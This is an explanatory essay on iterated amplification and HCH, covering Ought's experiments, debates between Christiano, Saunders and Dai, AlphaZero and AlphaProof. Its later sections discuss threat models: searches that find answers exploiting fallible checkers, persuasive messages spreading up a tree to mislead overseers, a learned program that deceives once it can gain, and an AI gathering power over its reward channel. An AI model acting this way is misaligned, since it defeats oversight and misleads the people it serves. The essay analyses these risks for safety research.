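The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that we should expect little from HCH because human organisations have a poor record of dividing up hard problems. Dai, though also sceptical of HCH, thought the comparison was weak. Economists attribute most of the waste in organisations to their members' differing interests, whereas copies of one person share the same interests. A tree also has far more labour available for coordination than a company does.

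Wentworth replied that start-ups he had worked at, with about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks the main difficulty is credit assignment, working out which parts of the work helped or harmed the result. For example, people can learn from prices where resources are most useful, which is valuable even when they share a goal.

Another commenter described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic whose residents spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. Although they trusted each other completely, the charge saved them a great deal of arguing, because everyone could use it to judge how much an outing would burden the others.

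Nodes in a search face the same difficulty. When two branches have found nothing so far, their parent has to decide which one deserves more work, and the evidence is spread over thousands of nodes that it will never hear from directly. One commenter suggested that 90% or even 99% of a tree's work could go into checking and organising the rest. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do this work too, and that it seemed at least as hard as the problems the tree was meant to solve. (He also worried about misleading messages that spread through a tree because they are persuasive.)

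### Ten minutes each

Ought tested some of these ideas on people. In its relay experiments, which followed an idea of Shlegeris's, volunteers took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and programming. Each person had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed them on to someone new. Ought (2018) reported that 98 people had signed up and had solved four of 40 problems, in 281 attempts that took about 47 hours in total.

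That result is poor but hard to interpret. The average problem got seven turns, or 70 minutes, and a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The players varied a lot in skill, and some could not have solved these problems alone either. No one ran a careful comparison with people working alone.

How the attempts failed is more informative. On one problem, 41 people took turns for almost seven hours in total, and a mistake in one line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in a ten-minute turn. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading what others had tried. The same player made the most progress when the notes listed a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. This did not require understanding the whole puzzle, but an earlier player had to understand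 enough of it to know that the test would be useful.

The players in the relay worked in a chain, and each could read the whole problem. Ought's other experiments that year used trees. Over seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations divided up questions, mostly reading questions from the SAT (the American college entrance exam, not the logic problem). In most sessions, each person had about 90 seconds per subquestion. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. They solved only a few within the hour, though Ought was confident that people could learn to answer them reliably with more practice and time. Ought calls this way of dividing up thinking "factored cognition". It found the approach neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and suspected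 that its tests had not yet reached the difficult part.

### Checking instead of finding

By 2019 Ought had switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to check answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku, and if experts can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild their skill from small steps. Producing answers to any interesting question also took extremely large trees.

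In the new set-up, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the entire review. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. For each question, a new judge had to decide which expert's answer was honest, and could ask further questions.

These trees also grew too large. One was still unfinished after more than two months, 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single path through the tree and deferred to each other everywhere else. This kept the trees small, but the experts, who had read everything, now judged which branch mattered instead of the nodes.

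In the last of these experiments, Ought (2020) removed the questioning and had experts write complete arguments in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, either directly or through smaller claims. A second expert added quotations to rebut each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. An argument failed if any of its steps failed. The experiment included 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and 2,722 judgements.

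| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 42% | 69% |

Accuracy rose with depth, but Ought chose the rule for combining the judgements afterwards, separately for each row, to get the best result while keeping false alarms low. With other rules, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% or 55%. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely. The experiment also could not show whether the deeper arguments were better than the simpler ones.

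Some of the mistakes came directly from the short context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. Remarks scattered through the review, such as one that a member of the group was a college graduate, made it clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. But the rebuttal had to consist of short quotations, and no short passage contained the correction. The judges had the background knowledge to understand the review, but they saw too little of it to use that knowledge.

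Evans (2020) shared these results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai later commented that they did not seem very conclusive and asked whether this was the final update, since Ought had talked about further experiments but did not seem to have reported any. Ought had ended the experiments in late 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

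Harth later gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook with a tree of people who did not know the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. Before working through his argument, he would have said 50 to 60%. He was more hopeful about checking arguments that skilled debaters had prepared, because the debaters choose the subquestions for the judge.

One reply to Harth was that nobody expected a small group of people to solve such an exercise without extra help. Ought had talked from early on about caching people's decisions and using machine learning to reach much larger trees. According to the same reply, it had also picked experiments that would support the approach if they succeeded but wouldn't refute it if they failed. Experiments with a few dozen people working for minutes at a time are weak evidence about a tree of millions, but a larger tree helps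 with a film review only if some node asks for the scattered remarks together, and the nodes that read one quotation each had no reason to ask.

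## How iterated amplification tries to learn the judgement in rounds

The nodes in Ought's experiments were people, who brought to each task only what they already knew. In iterated amplification, the nodes after the first round are copies of a trained model, and training can give a model judgement that no person in the tree had. A model trained on the results of a million searches may recognise branches that will fail, even if nobody can explain how it does so.

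Paul Christiano, William Saunders and Wei Dai discussed in 2018 whether this could remove the exponential cost. They did so in the comments under *Prize for probable problems*, a post in which Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. (Dai won half of the money, for criticisms of learning in small pieces, and Saunders won $2,000.)

### Searching in stages

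Saunders proposed that the tree should start with short strings, learn to solve those quickly, and use what it has learned to search longer ones. Suppose the tree begins with strings of 20 digits and tries all of them, which takes 2²⁰ (about a million) checks per problem. After many problems, distillation produces a fast model that solves a 20-digit problem in one call.

In the next round, the problems have 40 digits. The tree branches on the first 20 as before, then gives each of the million partial candidates to the model, which handles the other 20. If the model is perfect, the search takes about a million calls instead of 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) checks. Distillation then produces a model that answers 40-digit questions in one call, and the following round solves 60-digit problems with about a million calls each.

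Training takes many solved problems, so the total is much larger. If each round needs ten million examples, the first round alone takes about ten trillion checks. With smaller steps of one digit per round, a node needs only two calls per example, one for each value of the new digit. Sixty rounds would then take about 1.2 billion calls, plus the training itself.

This can't work for every problem. If the checker is a black box, no method is guaranteed to settle a 60-digit search in fewer than 2⁶⁰ checks, so no fast model can be perfect. A perfect model for Subset Sum whose size grew only polynomially with the number of digits would give small circuits for every problem in NP, and most theorists believe such circuits don't exist. The success of searching in stages therefore depends on how well a fast model can learn the answers.

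Real models make mistakes, and each round trains on the mistakes of the one before. Suppose each distillation independently loses 2% of the solutions the tree would have found. With 20 digits per round, a 60-digit search relies on a model distilled twice and finds the solution 96% of the time. With one digit per round, it relies on a model distilled 59 times and finds the solution only 30% of the time.

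The questions at the leaves also have to resemble the ones in training. In Subset Sum they do, because deciding on the first 20 of 40 numbers leaves a smaller Subset Sum problem, with 20 numbers and a reduced target. But fixing the first 20 digits of a hash function's 40-digit input doesn't leave a smaller hash function. The model would have to reason about the full program with half its input filled in, which its training on 20-digit inputs didn't prepare it to do.

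### The parity example

Dai didn't see how a model could apply what it had learned on short strings to longer ones. In his example, a model trained on strings of d₀ digits has learned that the first digit of the solution is almost always the parity of t (0 if t contains an even number of 1s, 1 if odd). The model tries that digit first, which halves its work.

Now a copy of this model at the top of a tree has to solve a problem with d₀ + 1 digits. It asks one copy for a solution that starts with 0 and another for a solution that starts with 1. Each question already fixes the first digit, so a rule about first digits doesn't help either copy, and each has to search all 2^d₀ remaining strings. The top copy could have skipped one of the searches by using the rule to decide what to ask, but it has no access to its own rule. Dai had made the same objection about people, who can't observe their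 own intuitions.

With d₀ = 20, the two searches together take 2²¹ checks, as many as an exhaustive search. If the top model could have applied its rule, 2²⁰ checks would almost always have been enough.

The loss does not build up from round to round, though. Once the tree has solved enough 21-digit problems, distillation will teach the model the parity rule again, this time for 21 digits. In Dai's example, the lack of access doubles the work needed to produce each round's examples.

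A more serious limit is that the parity rule supplies only one bit of information. It halves the search once, whatever its length, so a 60-digit search that used the rule perfectly would still take 2⁵⁹ checks. To stop the exponential growth, the model has to learn something about nearly every digit that a new round adds.

### Asking how promising a branch is

Saunders suggested also training the model to estimate how likely a search from a given partial candidate is to find a solution. The top node gets this estimate for 0 and for 1 before it starts either search. If t has an even number of 1s, the model might estimate 97% for 0 and 3% for 1, so the node searches from 0 first, without needing an explanation of the estimates.

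Saunders pointed out that this improves the average case but not the worst case. He compared the new question to the value networks in game-playing programs, which estimate who will win from a given position.

Every exhaustive search produces training data for this question. A 20-digit search has 2,097,151 nodes, and the finished search shows which of them had a solution below. If there is one solution, only 21 nodes did, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 99.999% of the time. The useful examples are the 20 forks on the way to the solution, where one branch leads to it and the other doesn't. The tree therefore does about a million checks for every 20 useful examples, at least until the model is good enough to skip branches.

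The model also has to judge strings longer than any in its training. Its estimates for 21 digits will be good if it has learned a form of the parity rule that applies at any length, but they may be worse than guessing if it has learned a pattern that only exists in 20-digit problems.

### Heuristics of another form

Dai replied that Saunders's question works only for heuristics whose form the designers know in advance. The model might instead have learned to run some algorithm G on t to get a list of guesses for s, and then to check them in order. The continued fraction in the story about Ramanujan's street is a heuristic of this type. It produces one possible answer after another without estimating the chance that the answer starts with a 0.

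A list of guesses does imply such estimates. If G produces 1,000 equally likely guesses, the chance for a partial candidate is the share of guesses that begin with it. At most 1,000 partial candidates at each level have any chance at all, and the tree asks about two extensions of each, so a 60-digit search takes at most 120,000 questions. This is wasteful compared with checking the 1,000 guesses, but nothing like 2⁶⁰. The difficulty is that the model has to answer each question in one quick call, and the obvious way to find the share is to run G to the end. (A node could instead ask the model for its guesses and check them, which leaves the tree only the job of checking.)

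Saunders thought the model didn't have to carry over every heuristic, as long as it carried over enough to let each round search deeper with a reasonable amount of computation. He suspected variations on the question about likelihood might carry over much of what was needed. His example was the original AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned to predict the moves of human experts. It did not learn everything the experts knew, but it learned enough to guide a search that played better.

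Even a mediocre heuristic makes the top of the tree small enough to search in each round. Suppose a round adds 20 binary digits and a model already handles the rest. Without a heuristic, the tree has to try about a million beginnings. A calibrated heuristic that picks the right digit 80% of the time leaves about 14 of the 20 bits uncertain, so the tree has to try about 22,000. At 95% accuracy, fewer than six bits are uncertain, and about 50 beginnings are enough.

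None of this helps if the model at the leaves gets worse as the strings get longer, a problem Saunders recognised. There is no obstacle if a model that has learned to run G on short problems can apply it directly to longer ones, but the simple training methods of the time were poor at that kind of generalisation. He pointed to neural networks with an external memory as an attempt to do better. He conceded that there might be a range of ability in which a model trained directly, without regard for safety, could solve problems that an amplified one could not, and he wasn't sure that his answers fully solved the problem.

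He asked for a concrete problem that people can solve but whose heuristics don't carry over from small cases to large ones. Searching for the input to a hash function wouldn't count, because people can't do it either. Nobody in the exchange produced such a problem, so Dai's objection remains a possibility, and Saunders's proposal still lacks a reason to expect the model to stay accurate at greater lengths. There is probably no general answer, because accuracy at greater lengths depends on whether a problem's solutions follow patterns that a network can learn.

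### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Christiano claimed that amplification with a search inside it has the same structure as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. Dai questioned this because the search would be exponentially slow and reinforcement learning presumably isn't. Christiano answered that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, also has an exponentially large tree to search. It explores a small part of the tree, trains a model to imitate the result quickly and imperfectly, and then uses that model at the leaves of the next search, which in effect reaches deeper.

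He had described the parallel in more detail in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), which discusses AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes that program in detail. A neural network reads a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first the network is random.

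To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and steps down the tree of possible games. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of Q + U, where Q is the average estimate from earlier simulations that went that way, and U is proportional to

P / (1 + N).

P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries promising moves first, and a move's bonus shrinks as its visits add up. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. After the simulations, the program picks its move according to how often they chose each one.

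After each game, training adjusts the network in two ways. It brings the network's move probabilities closer to the choices that the search made, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next searches. In Christiano's terms, the search is amplification and the training is distillation. (His post also mentions playing games out to see who wins. AlphaGo Zero does that in its training games but not within the search.)

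The search covers a tiny part of the tree. An empty board allows 361 moves with 360 replies each, so 1,600 simulations could not try every pair of opening moves. Over three days of training, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that makes roughly 1.6 trillion simulations, far fewer than the number of possible games.

Silver and colleagues also measured how much of the search's skill the network had learned. After a longer run of 40 days, they tested the network without search, having it play its most probable move. It reached 3,055 on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. That made it almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which was rated 3,144 and beat the European champion in 2015 by searching with 176 graphics processors. With search, the new program reached 5,185, so distillation still left out much of the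 search's skill.

AlphaGo Zero had one weakness that fits Saunders's worry about applying a learned procedure at greater length. It understood ladders much later in training than many subtler ideas. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, and it can run across the entire board. Beginners learn ladders early because each step is forced and a person can follow the sequence.

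AlphaZero used the same method for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. In 100 games against Stockfish with a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

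### What games provide that other searches lack

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post, noted that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random. The network therefore learns something from every game, from the first day. But in a 60-digit search with one solution, practically every candidate the model will ever try fails. This is why Saunders's proposal has to begin with strings short enough to search completely.

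Mistakes also matter less in games. A player only needs to choose better moves than the opponent and can often recover from a poor one, whereas a candidate with one wrong digit fails the check.

Another difference, noted by a commenter on the prize post, is that AlphaZero replaces the human judge with the rules of the game, which determine the winner without error, cover the whole board, and don't depend on the model's help. The commenter suggested removing these properties one at a time to see whether training became unstable. Christiano agreed with Steiner that AlphaGo Zero has a firmer basis than amplification in general and is more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for his own experiments. In a search problem, the checker plays the same part as the rules of Go, so search is one of the cases where the comparison with AlphaZero works best.

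### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether training stays stable when a model learns from answers that it helped to produce, with no outside source of correct answers. In each of five small tasks, the model X reads a large set of facts and answers questions about them, while the hand-written program H splits the questions. H can also ask for single facts, such as whether two points are linked, and always gets the correct answer. A second network, trained to imitate H, took H's place most of the time.

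| Task | Question for the model | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after up to 63 shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total of a function over all matching strings? | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
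| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | 24,000 |

Amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model of the same kind trained on the correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question because it had to work out its own training answers. Producing one answer took between three and ten calls to each network, but the researchers used each answer about ten times in training. Amplification needed only the thousands of calls to H in the table, instead of tens of millions of correct answers.

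X was always less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. The combined system was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than X was on the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X to produce one. These losses were small enough for X to reach the full size of the tasks, but the deepest questions were only about five doublings deep.

Wildcard search looks most like the binary-string example. To find the total for a pattern with six stars, a tree that splits one star at a time needs 64 leaves and 127 nodes. After training, X gives the total in one step. But the function has only 64 possible inputs, and X reads all its non-zero values before it gets the question. An ordinary program could add them up almost instantly. In a real search, the checker is a short program and there is no table to read, since a table for 60 digits would have 2⁶⁰ entries. The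 experiment shows that a network can learn to add up a table through a tree of partial totals, but it doesn't test whether a network can learn to find one string among exponentially many.

In the shortest-path task, X comes closer to learning to judge branches. The map has 64 points and 128 one-way links. To find the distance from x to y, H first checks for a direct link. If there isn't one, H asks X for the first point on the way from x to y, then for the distance from that point to y, and adds one. This takes little work if X picks the right point, but at the start X answers at random.

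H improves X's choice of direction by comparing it with an alternative. It asks X for the first point on the route, then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It discards any suggestion that has no link from x. If both remain, it asks X how far each is from the destination and returns the closer one. As X gets better at estimating distances, H makes better choices, and X learns from them to choose better directions. H never tries all the routes. Like AlphaGo Zero, the system learned which branch to follow by searching slightly beyond its current judgement, but it did so without an outside score.

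X received the entire map as input, while H saw only single links and X's replies. A tree of short-context nodes can therefore train a model that takes in the whole problem at once. But the training answers still come from those nodes, so if they all miss something, as Ought's judges did with the film review, X learns to miss it too.

The researchers gave H its method for splitting each task, and all five tasks have known efficient solutions. They said the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them when the splitting is messy. They also chose a range of training questions that covered every subquestion H would ask. In a realistic task, designers would have to work out that range, and the model would do badly on any subquestion they had overlooked.

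### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, applies AlphaZero's loop to mathematical proofs. Its network reads an unfinished proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then suggests next steps and estimates how much remains to be proved. A tree search explores the suggestions, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The network then learns from the completed proofs and guides later searches better.

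A failed proof attempt doesn't show how close it came, so AlphaProof, like the binary-string search, needs easier problems to learn from. It trained on millions of statements that a language model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical writing. For the hardest problems, it also generated millions of variations on each one and trained on those before returning to the original. AlphaProof's easier cases are related theorems, whereas Saunders would have used shorter strings. AlphaProof therefore doesn't need to extend a heuristic to greater lengths, but a person or model has to produce variations that are easier and still relevant.

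At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored at the silver-medal level. Its learned judgement made these searches possible, but they still took days of computing, while contestants get nine hours.

AlphaProof's network reads the whole state of the proof at every step, so its results are not evidence about nodes that see only fragments. They do show that a network can learn judgement through rounds of training in a domain where there are enormously many candidates and almost all fail.

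### What a competitor would pay

Christiano wanted amplification to be competitive, meaning that a safe system should do nearly as well as an unsafe one at a similar cost. Otherwise, developers would have a strong incentive to use the unsafe one. His long-term goal was a safe counterpart for each powerful AI technique. He started with two kinds of reinforcement learning, one that trains a model to act without looking ahead and one that, like AlphaZero, plans by searching. He said he was content for amplification to fail at a task if a reinforcement learner could not solve it either. An exponential cost therefore counts against amplification only where a competing technique avoids it.

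The compute needed after training is the easier problem, because users run only the fast distilled model. Saunders argued that this takes the same amount of compute as running an unsafe model of the same design. The tree of humans or copies exists only during training, and never at full size. But a distilled model may be much weaker than the search that trained it, as the ratings of AlphaGo Zero's network show. Anyone who wants the stronger performance has to run a search on every question, however they trained the model.

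A competing training method rewards a model whenever it writes a string that passes the checker. At 20 digits, an untrained model succeeds about once in a million attempts, which is no better than trying every string. If the method adds one digit at a time, a model that has mastered 20 digits and picks the new one at random succeeds in about half its attempts. The competing method therefore needs about two attempts per success, while amplification needs two calls per example, so in this idealised case they use almost the same amount of compute. If the new digits follow no pattern, both methods fail.

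AlphaZero shows how much of a system's computing can go to search, even when the system is built with no concern for safety. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the training games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. The finished program played on a machine with four such chips. The computing needed can also fall quickly, and a safe method has to keep up with such improvements. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026, the robotics researcher Eric Jang said that KataGo, an open-source project by David Wu, had by 2020 cut the computing needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40.

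The idealised comparison leaves out the human time that amplification needs and the work of making distillation safe. If people had made the 24,000 decisions in the shortest-path task, at 15 minutes each, the work would have taken 6,000 hours, or about three years for one full-time worker. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more decisions. Distillation needs safety work because a model can learn to imitate good answers in training and still behave badly elsewhere. Christiano thought the difficult part was searching so widely without introducing harmful optimisation.

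Ofer, a commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post, estimated how much longer OpenAI would need to build a general AI system if it used only amplification, with a form of supervised learning that people could trust for the distillation step. He gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times, and 60% for at most a hundred times. He based these guesses on the view that an unrestricted search for the best learning method will usually beat a restricted one. Dai similarly thought that a developer who optimises for efficiency alone will probably get more of it than one who also has to optimise for safety. Christiano was more optimistic, and put the chance that things would turn out fine without any coordination at about 50%.

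Dai also suggested that a powerful reinforcement learner might eventually run any algorithm, including AI techniques its designers never considered, so competing with it could mean competing with every possible AI. Christiano replied that he meant to match only the optimisation that the training algorithm itself performs, and that any techniques a trained agent later adopts are a separate problem. For example, an agent might learn to use a SAT solver for logic problems. An amplified model could use the same solver, and its overseers could easily check any solution it returned. But if the solver reported that no solution exists, they would need to check a proof that might be exponentially long.

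## What a very wide search selects for

Even if a tree could run an exponentially wide search, the result might not be safe to use. The width does no harm if the checker is exact, as when the tree looks for values that satisfy a logic formula or for a proof that a program can verify line by line, because wrong candidates fail however many there are. But for many of the tasks Christiano had in mind, such as comparing two transit plans, the checker is a person or a tree of people, who will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

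Suppose the checker always accepts the right answer and also accepts one wrong candidate in a million. A search through all strings of 20 binary digits then returns about one false answer along with the true one. A search through 40 digits has 2⁴⁰ candidates, about 1.1 trillion, and returns about 1.1 million false answers. Each extra digit doubles the number of false answers. The tree cannot pick out the true answer, because the checker was its only test.

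A heuristic reduces the problem because the tree checks fewer candidates. The heuristic that is right about 95% of digits typically leaves 17 bits of a 60-digit search uncertain. If the tree tries candidates in order of probability, it checks at most about 149,000 before it reaches the solution, and the same checker would wrongly accept 0.15 of them on average. In general, a checker that accepts one wrong candidate in 2ᵇ can support a blind search of about b digits, and the heuristic has to determine the rest. This is slightly optimistic, since the wrong candidates that a good heuristic proposes are more plausible than random strings and more likely to be accepted.

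### The candidate with the highest score

Many systems give each candidate a score and return the highest. A wide search then favours the candidates that the checker overrates most. Suppose the scores of wrong candidates follow a bell curve, and the right answer scores five standard deviations above their average. Among 1,000 candidates, the highest-scoring wrong answer is usually a little over three standard deviations above average, so the system returns the right answer. Among 2⁴⁰ candidates, more than 300,000 wrong answers score higher than the right one, and the highest is about seven standard deviations above average.

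In this example the wrong answers do well by luck. According to *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating AI models, a checker's false-acceptance rate also tends to rise under sustained optimisation, as the models find candidates that it wrongly accepts. The design therefore gives priority to checks whose error rate does not depend on how a candidate was produced, such as machine-checked proofs and tests that run a program.

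Tests are less safe than proofs, however. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that gave the expected output on every test in a benchmark but was wrong on another valid input. A wide search will find such programs, possibly before it finds a correct one. The paper proposes having a model look for inputs on which the candidate programs disagree and adding those inputs to the tests.

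### Experiments with fallible checkers

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how checker errors reduce accuracy in a small search. A language model with about a billion parameters answered 1,319 school mathematics questions, 32 times each, and a checker picked one answer per question. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time. With a perfect checker, the chosen answer was right 77.2% of the time, the maximum possible, because the other questions had no right answer among the 32. Reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts lowered accuracy to 53.1%. With 30% reversed it was 28.7%, and with 50% it was no better than a single attempt.

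Reversing 10% of a checker's verdicts does so much damage because right answers are often rare. If one answer in 32 is right, the checker accepts it nine times in ten but also accepts about three wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer, which needs no checker, scored 45.5%, so using a checker with 30% of its verdicts reversed was worse than using none.

False answers are most common on the hardest problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

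(1 − α)ε / ρ,

where α is the chance that an attempt is right, ε is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one, and ρ is the share of attempts that it accepts. Suppose ε is 1% and the checker accepts every right answer. If half of all attempts pass, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 2% pass, about half of them are. The researchers asked human experts to recheck accepted answers, and the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

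In iterated amplification, the questions that need the widest search would therefore also supply the least reliable training data.

### Messages that persuade

So far the false answers have come from the leaves, and a single checker has judged them. In a tree like HCH, every parent also judges what its children report. Wentworth described how this could go wrong. A node deep in the tree ignores its question and replies with an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the parent passes it on, whether or not it is true. Parents near the top then choose among the most persuasive messages from enormous numbers of nodes.

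This selection is severe when the tree has many levels. In a tree of 40 levels, a message that each parent passes on with probability 50% reaches the top about once in a trillion times. If the probability is 90%, the message reaches the top 1.5% of the time, and if it is 99%, the message reaches the top 67% of the time.

Dai doubted that experience with human institutions could show that this would happen among copies with shared aims, and asked instead for a theory or model of HCH itself. Wentworth answered that the selection happens whatever the nodes intend. People tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without meaning to, which makes the answers more convincing and helps them spread.

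Dai has a good point about the evidence, since no human organisation is made of copies. But shared aims don't make anyone harder to mislead. Copying makes misleading them easier, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the copy above it.

When a search problem has an exact checker, parents can protect themselves by accepting only strings that pass it. A commenter suggested a looser version for scientific questions, in which the people in the tree have a laboratory and can test many of the claims they receive. Wentworth said this would make him a lot more optimistic. He also expected copies of himself to look out for such messages, but he distrusted this expectation because most people probably expect the same of their own copies.

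Christiano himself raised this danger in *Universality and security amplification*, where he worried that patterns spreading through the group might pursue goals of their own. He thought the methods for protecting individual nodes could probably be applied to groups too, but said the tools to analyse the problem were missing and that it felt "pretty complicated and confusing".

### Safe search

Christiano saw no difficulty in running an exponential search inside amplification if safety didn't matter. The hard part was doing it "without introducing malign optimization", meaning optimisation that works against the people the system is supposed to help.

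Christiano explained the risk in more detail in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a 2018 post by Yudkowsky. If people solve a problem by insight, the tree can replace the insight with a brute-force search, perhaps through ideas a person might propose. That search may find an attack on the nodes that evaluate the solutions. The evaluation can use a much larger tree than the search did, so Christiano's question was whether it can be made secure, and in particular whether people who each read very little can carry it out securely.

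A second risk arises when the answer is a program. A search for one that predicts some data well might find a program that reasons about its own situation and predicts accurately until it can gain something by misleading people. Christiano argued that such a program has to do this reasoning somewhere, so a tree that can follow the reasoning can detect the deception. Following it should take only the searches that the program itself performs, which are easier than the search that found the program. The argument fails if nobody can split the program's reasoning into pieces small enough for each node to handle.

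One commenter objected that a heuristic search could account for safety as it goes, so that dangerous candidates rarely come up, whereas brute force evaluates them all. Christiano agreed that brute force only turns the problem of finding a good solution into one of evaluating solutions securely.

An exact checker may also check too little. In Yudkowsky's example, people want a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and verify it by running it. A program that solves the cubes and also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals would pass the same test. This matters a great deal when people will run the answer, but not when the answer is a list of true and false values, which does nothing by itself.

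### A perfect optimiser

Christiano later isolated the safety problem by assuming that search takes very little computation. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019), he imagined a magic box called Opt. Given a program U that scores every string of n binary digits, Opt returns the string with the highest score. It uses only n times as much computation as running U once, instead of 2ⁿ times, so a 60-digit search would take as much computation as 60 runs of U. He asked whether anyone could use such a box to build a safe AI.

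An unsafe AI is easy to build with two calls to Opt. The first finds a program that predicts the data from a set of sensors, including a reward channel. The second finds a policy (a program that chooses actions) that earns a high reward when it interacts with the first program's predictions. If the reward channel is hard to influence, such a policy may gather power to control it.

Christiano wanted a safe AI that gathers influence as effectively as an unsafe one, with nearly the same resources, but leaves people in charge of that influence. He proposed using Opt to find a second policy that answers questions truthfully using all the knowledge contained in the first. Someone would have to find a score that rewards such answers and show that the second policy need only be slightly more complicated than the first.

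Iterated amplification doesn't fit this setting well, because each new model would need its own call to Opt, while the unsafe AI needs only two calls. Christiano noted a possible exception, in which copies of a policy half as long can supervise each new policy. The lengths would then add up to n + n/2 + n/4 and so on, which is less than 2n, so the whole series would use only about twice the resources of the last call.

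Buck, a commenter, pointed out that Opt can search for an input on which a given policy behaves badly, but it can't search directly for the policy with the best worst-case behaviour, because the scoring program would have to call Opt itself. People could still find a policy, search for an input that makes it misbehave, and refuse to run it if one turns up. Ofer doubted that anyone could write a program that recognises bad behaviour on any input. Christiano replied that this was the hope, and that Opt might do most of the work. The safety of a perfect search therefore depends on how well such a program works.

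Christiano said he would work on the problem "at least a little" and encouraged others to try. He would also have welcomed a clear argument that it can't be solved. Dai warned that even if the problem can't be solved, there might be no short argument showing this. He compared the question to proving that no cipher above a certain speed can be secure, which cryptographers don't know how to do. The discussion ended without a solution or an impossibility argument.

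### Voting among copies

An obvious way to improve a fallible checker is to take a majority vote of several judges. If each judge misjudges 10% of candidates and their mistakes are independent, the number of false answers in a 40-digit search falls quickly as judges are added.

| Judges | Chance that a majority accepts a wrong candidate | False answers among 2⁴⁰ candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 billion |
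| 3 | 2.8% | 31 billion |
| 11 | 0.03% | 325 million |
| 21 | 1.4 in a million | 1.5 million |
| 49 | 0.6 in a trillion | 0.6 |

Each tenfold widening of the search needs only one or two more judges. Thirteen judges would be enough if all of them had to accept, but they would reject the right answer three times out of four. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that when judges make independent mistakes and each accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the number needed grows only logarithmically as the tolerated error rate falls. A judge that accepts wrong answers more often is just as useful, because the system can reverse its verdicts. Language models have already used this kind of voting to complete a million simple steps without a mistake.

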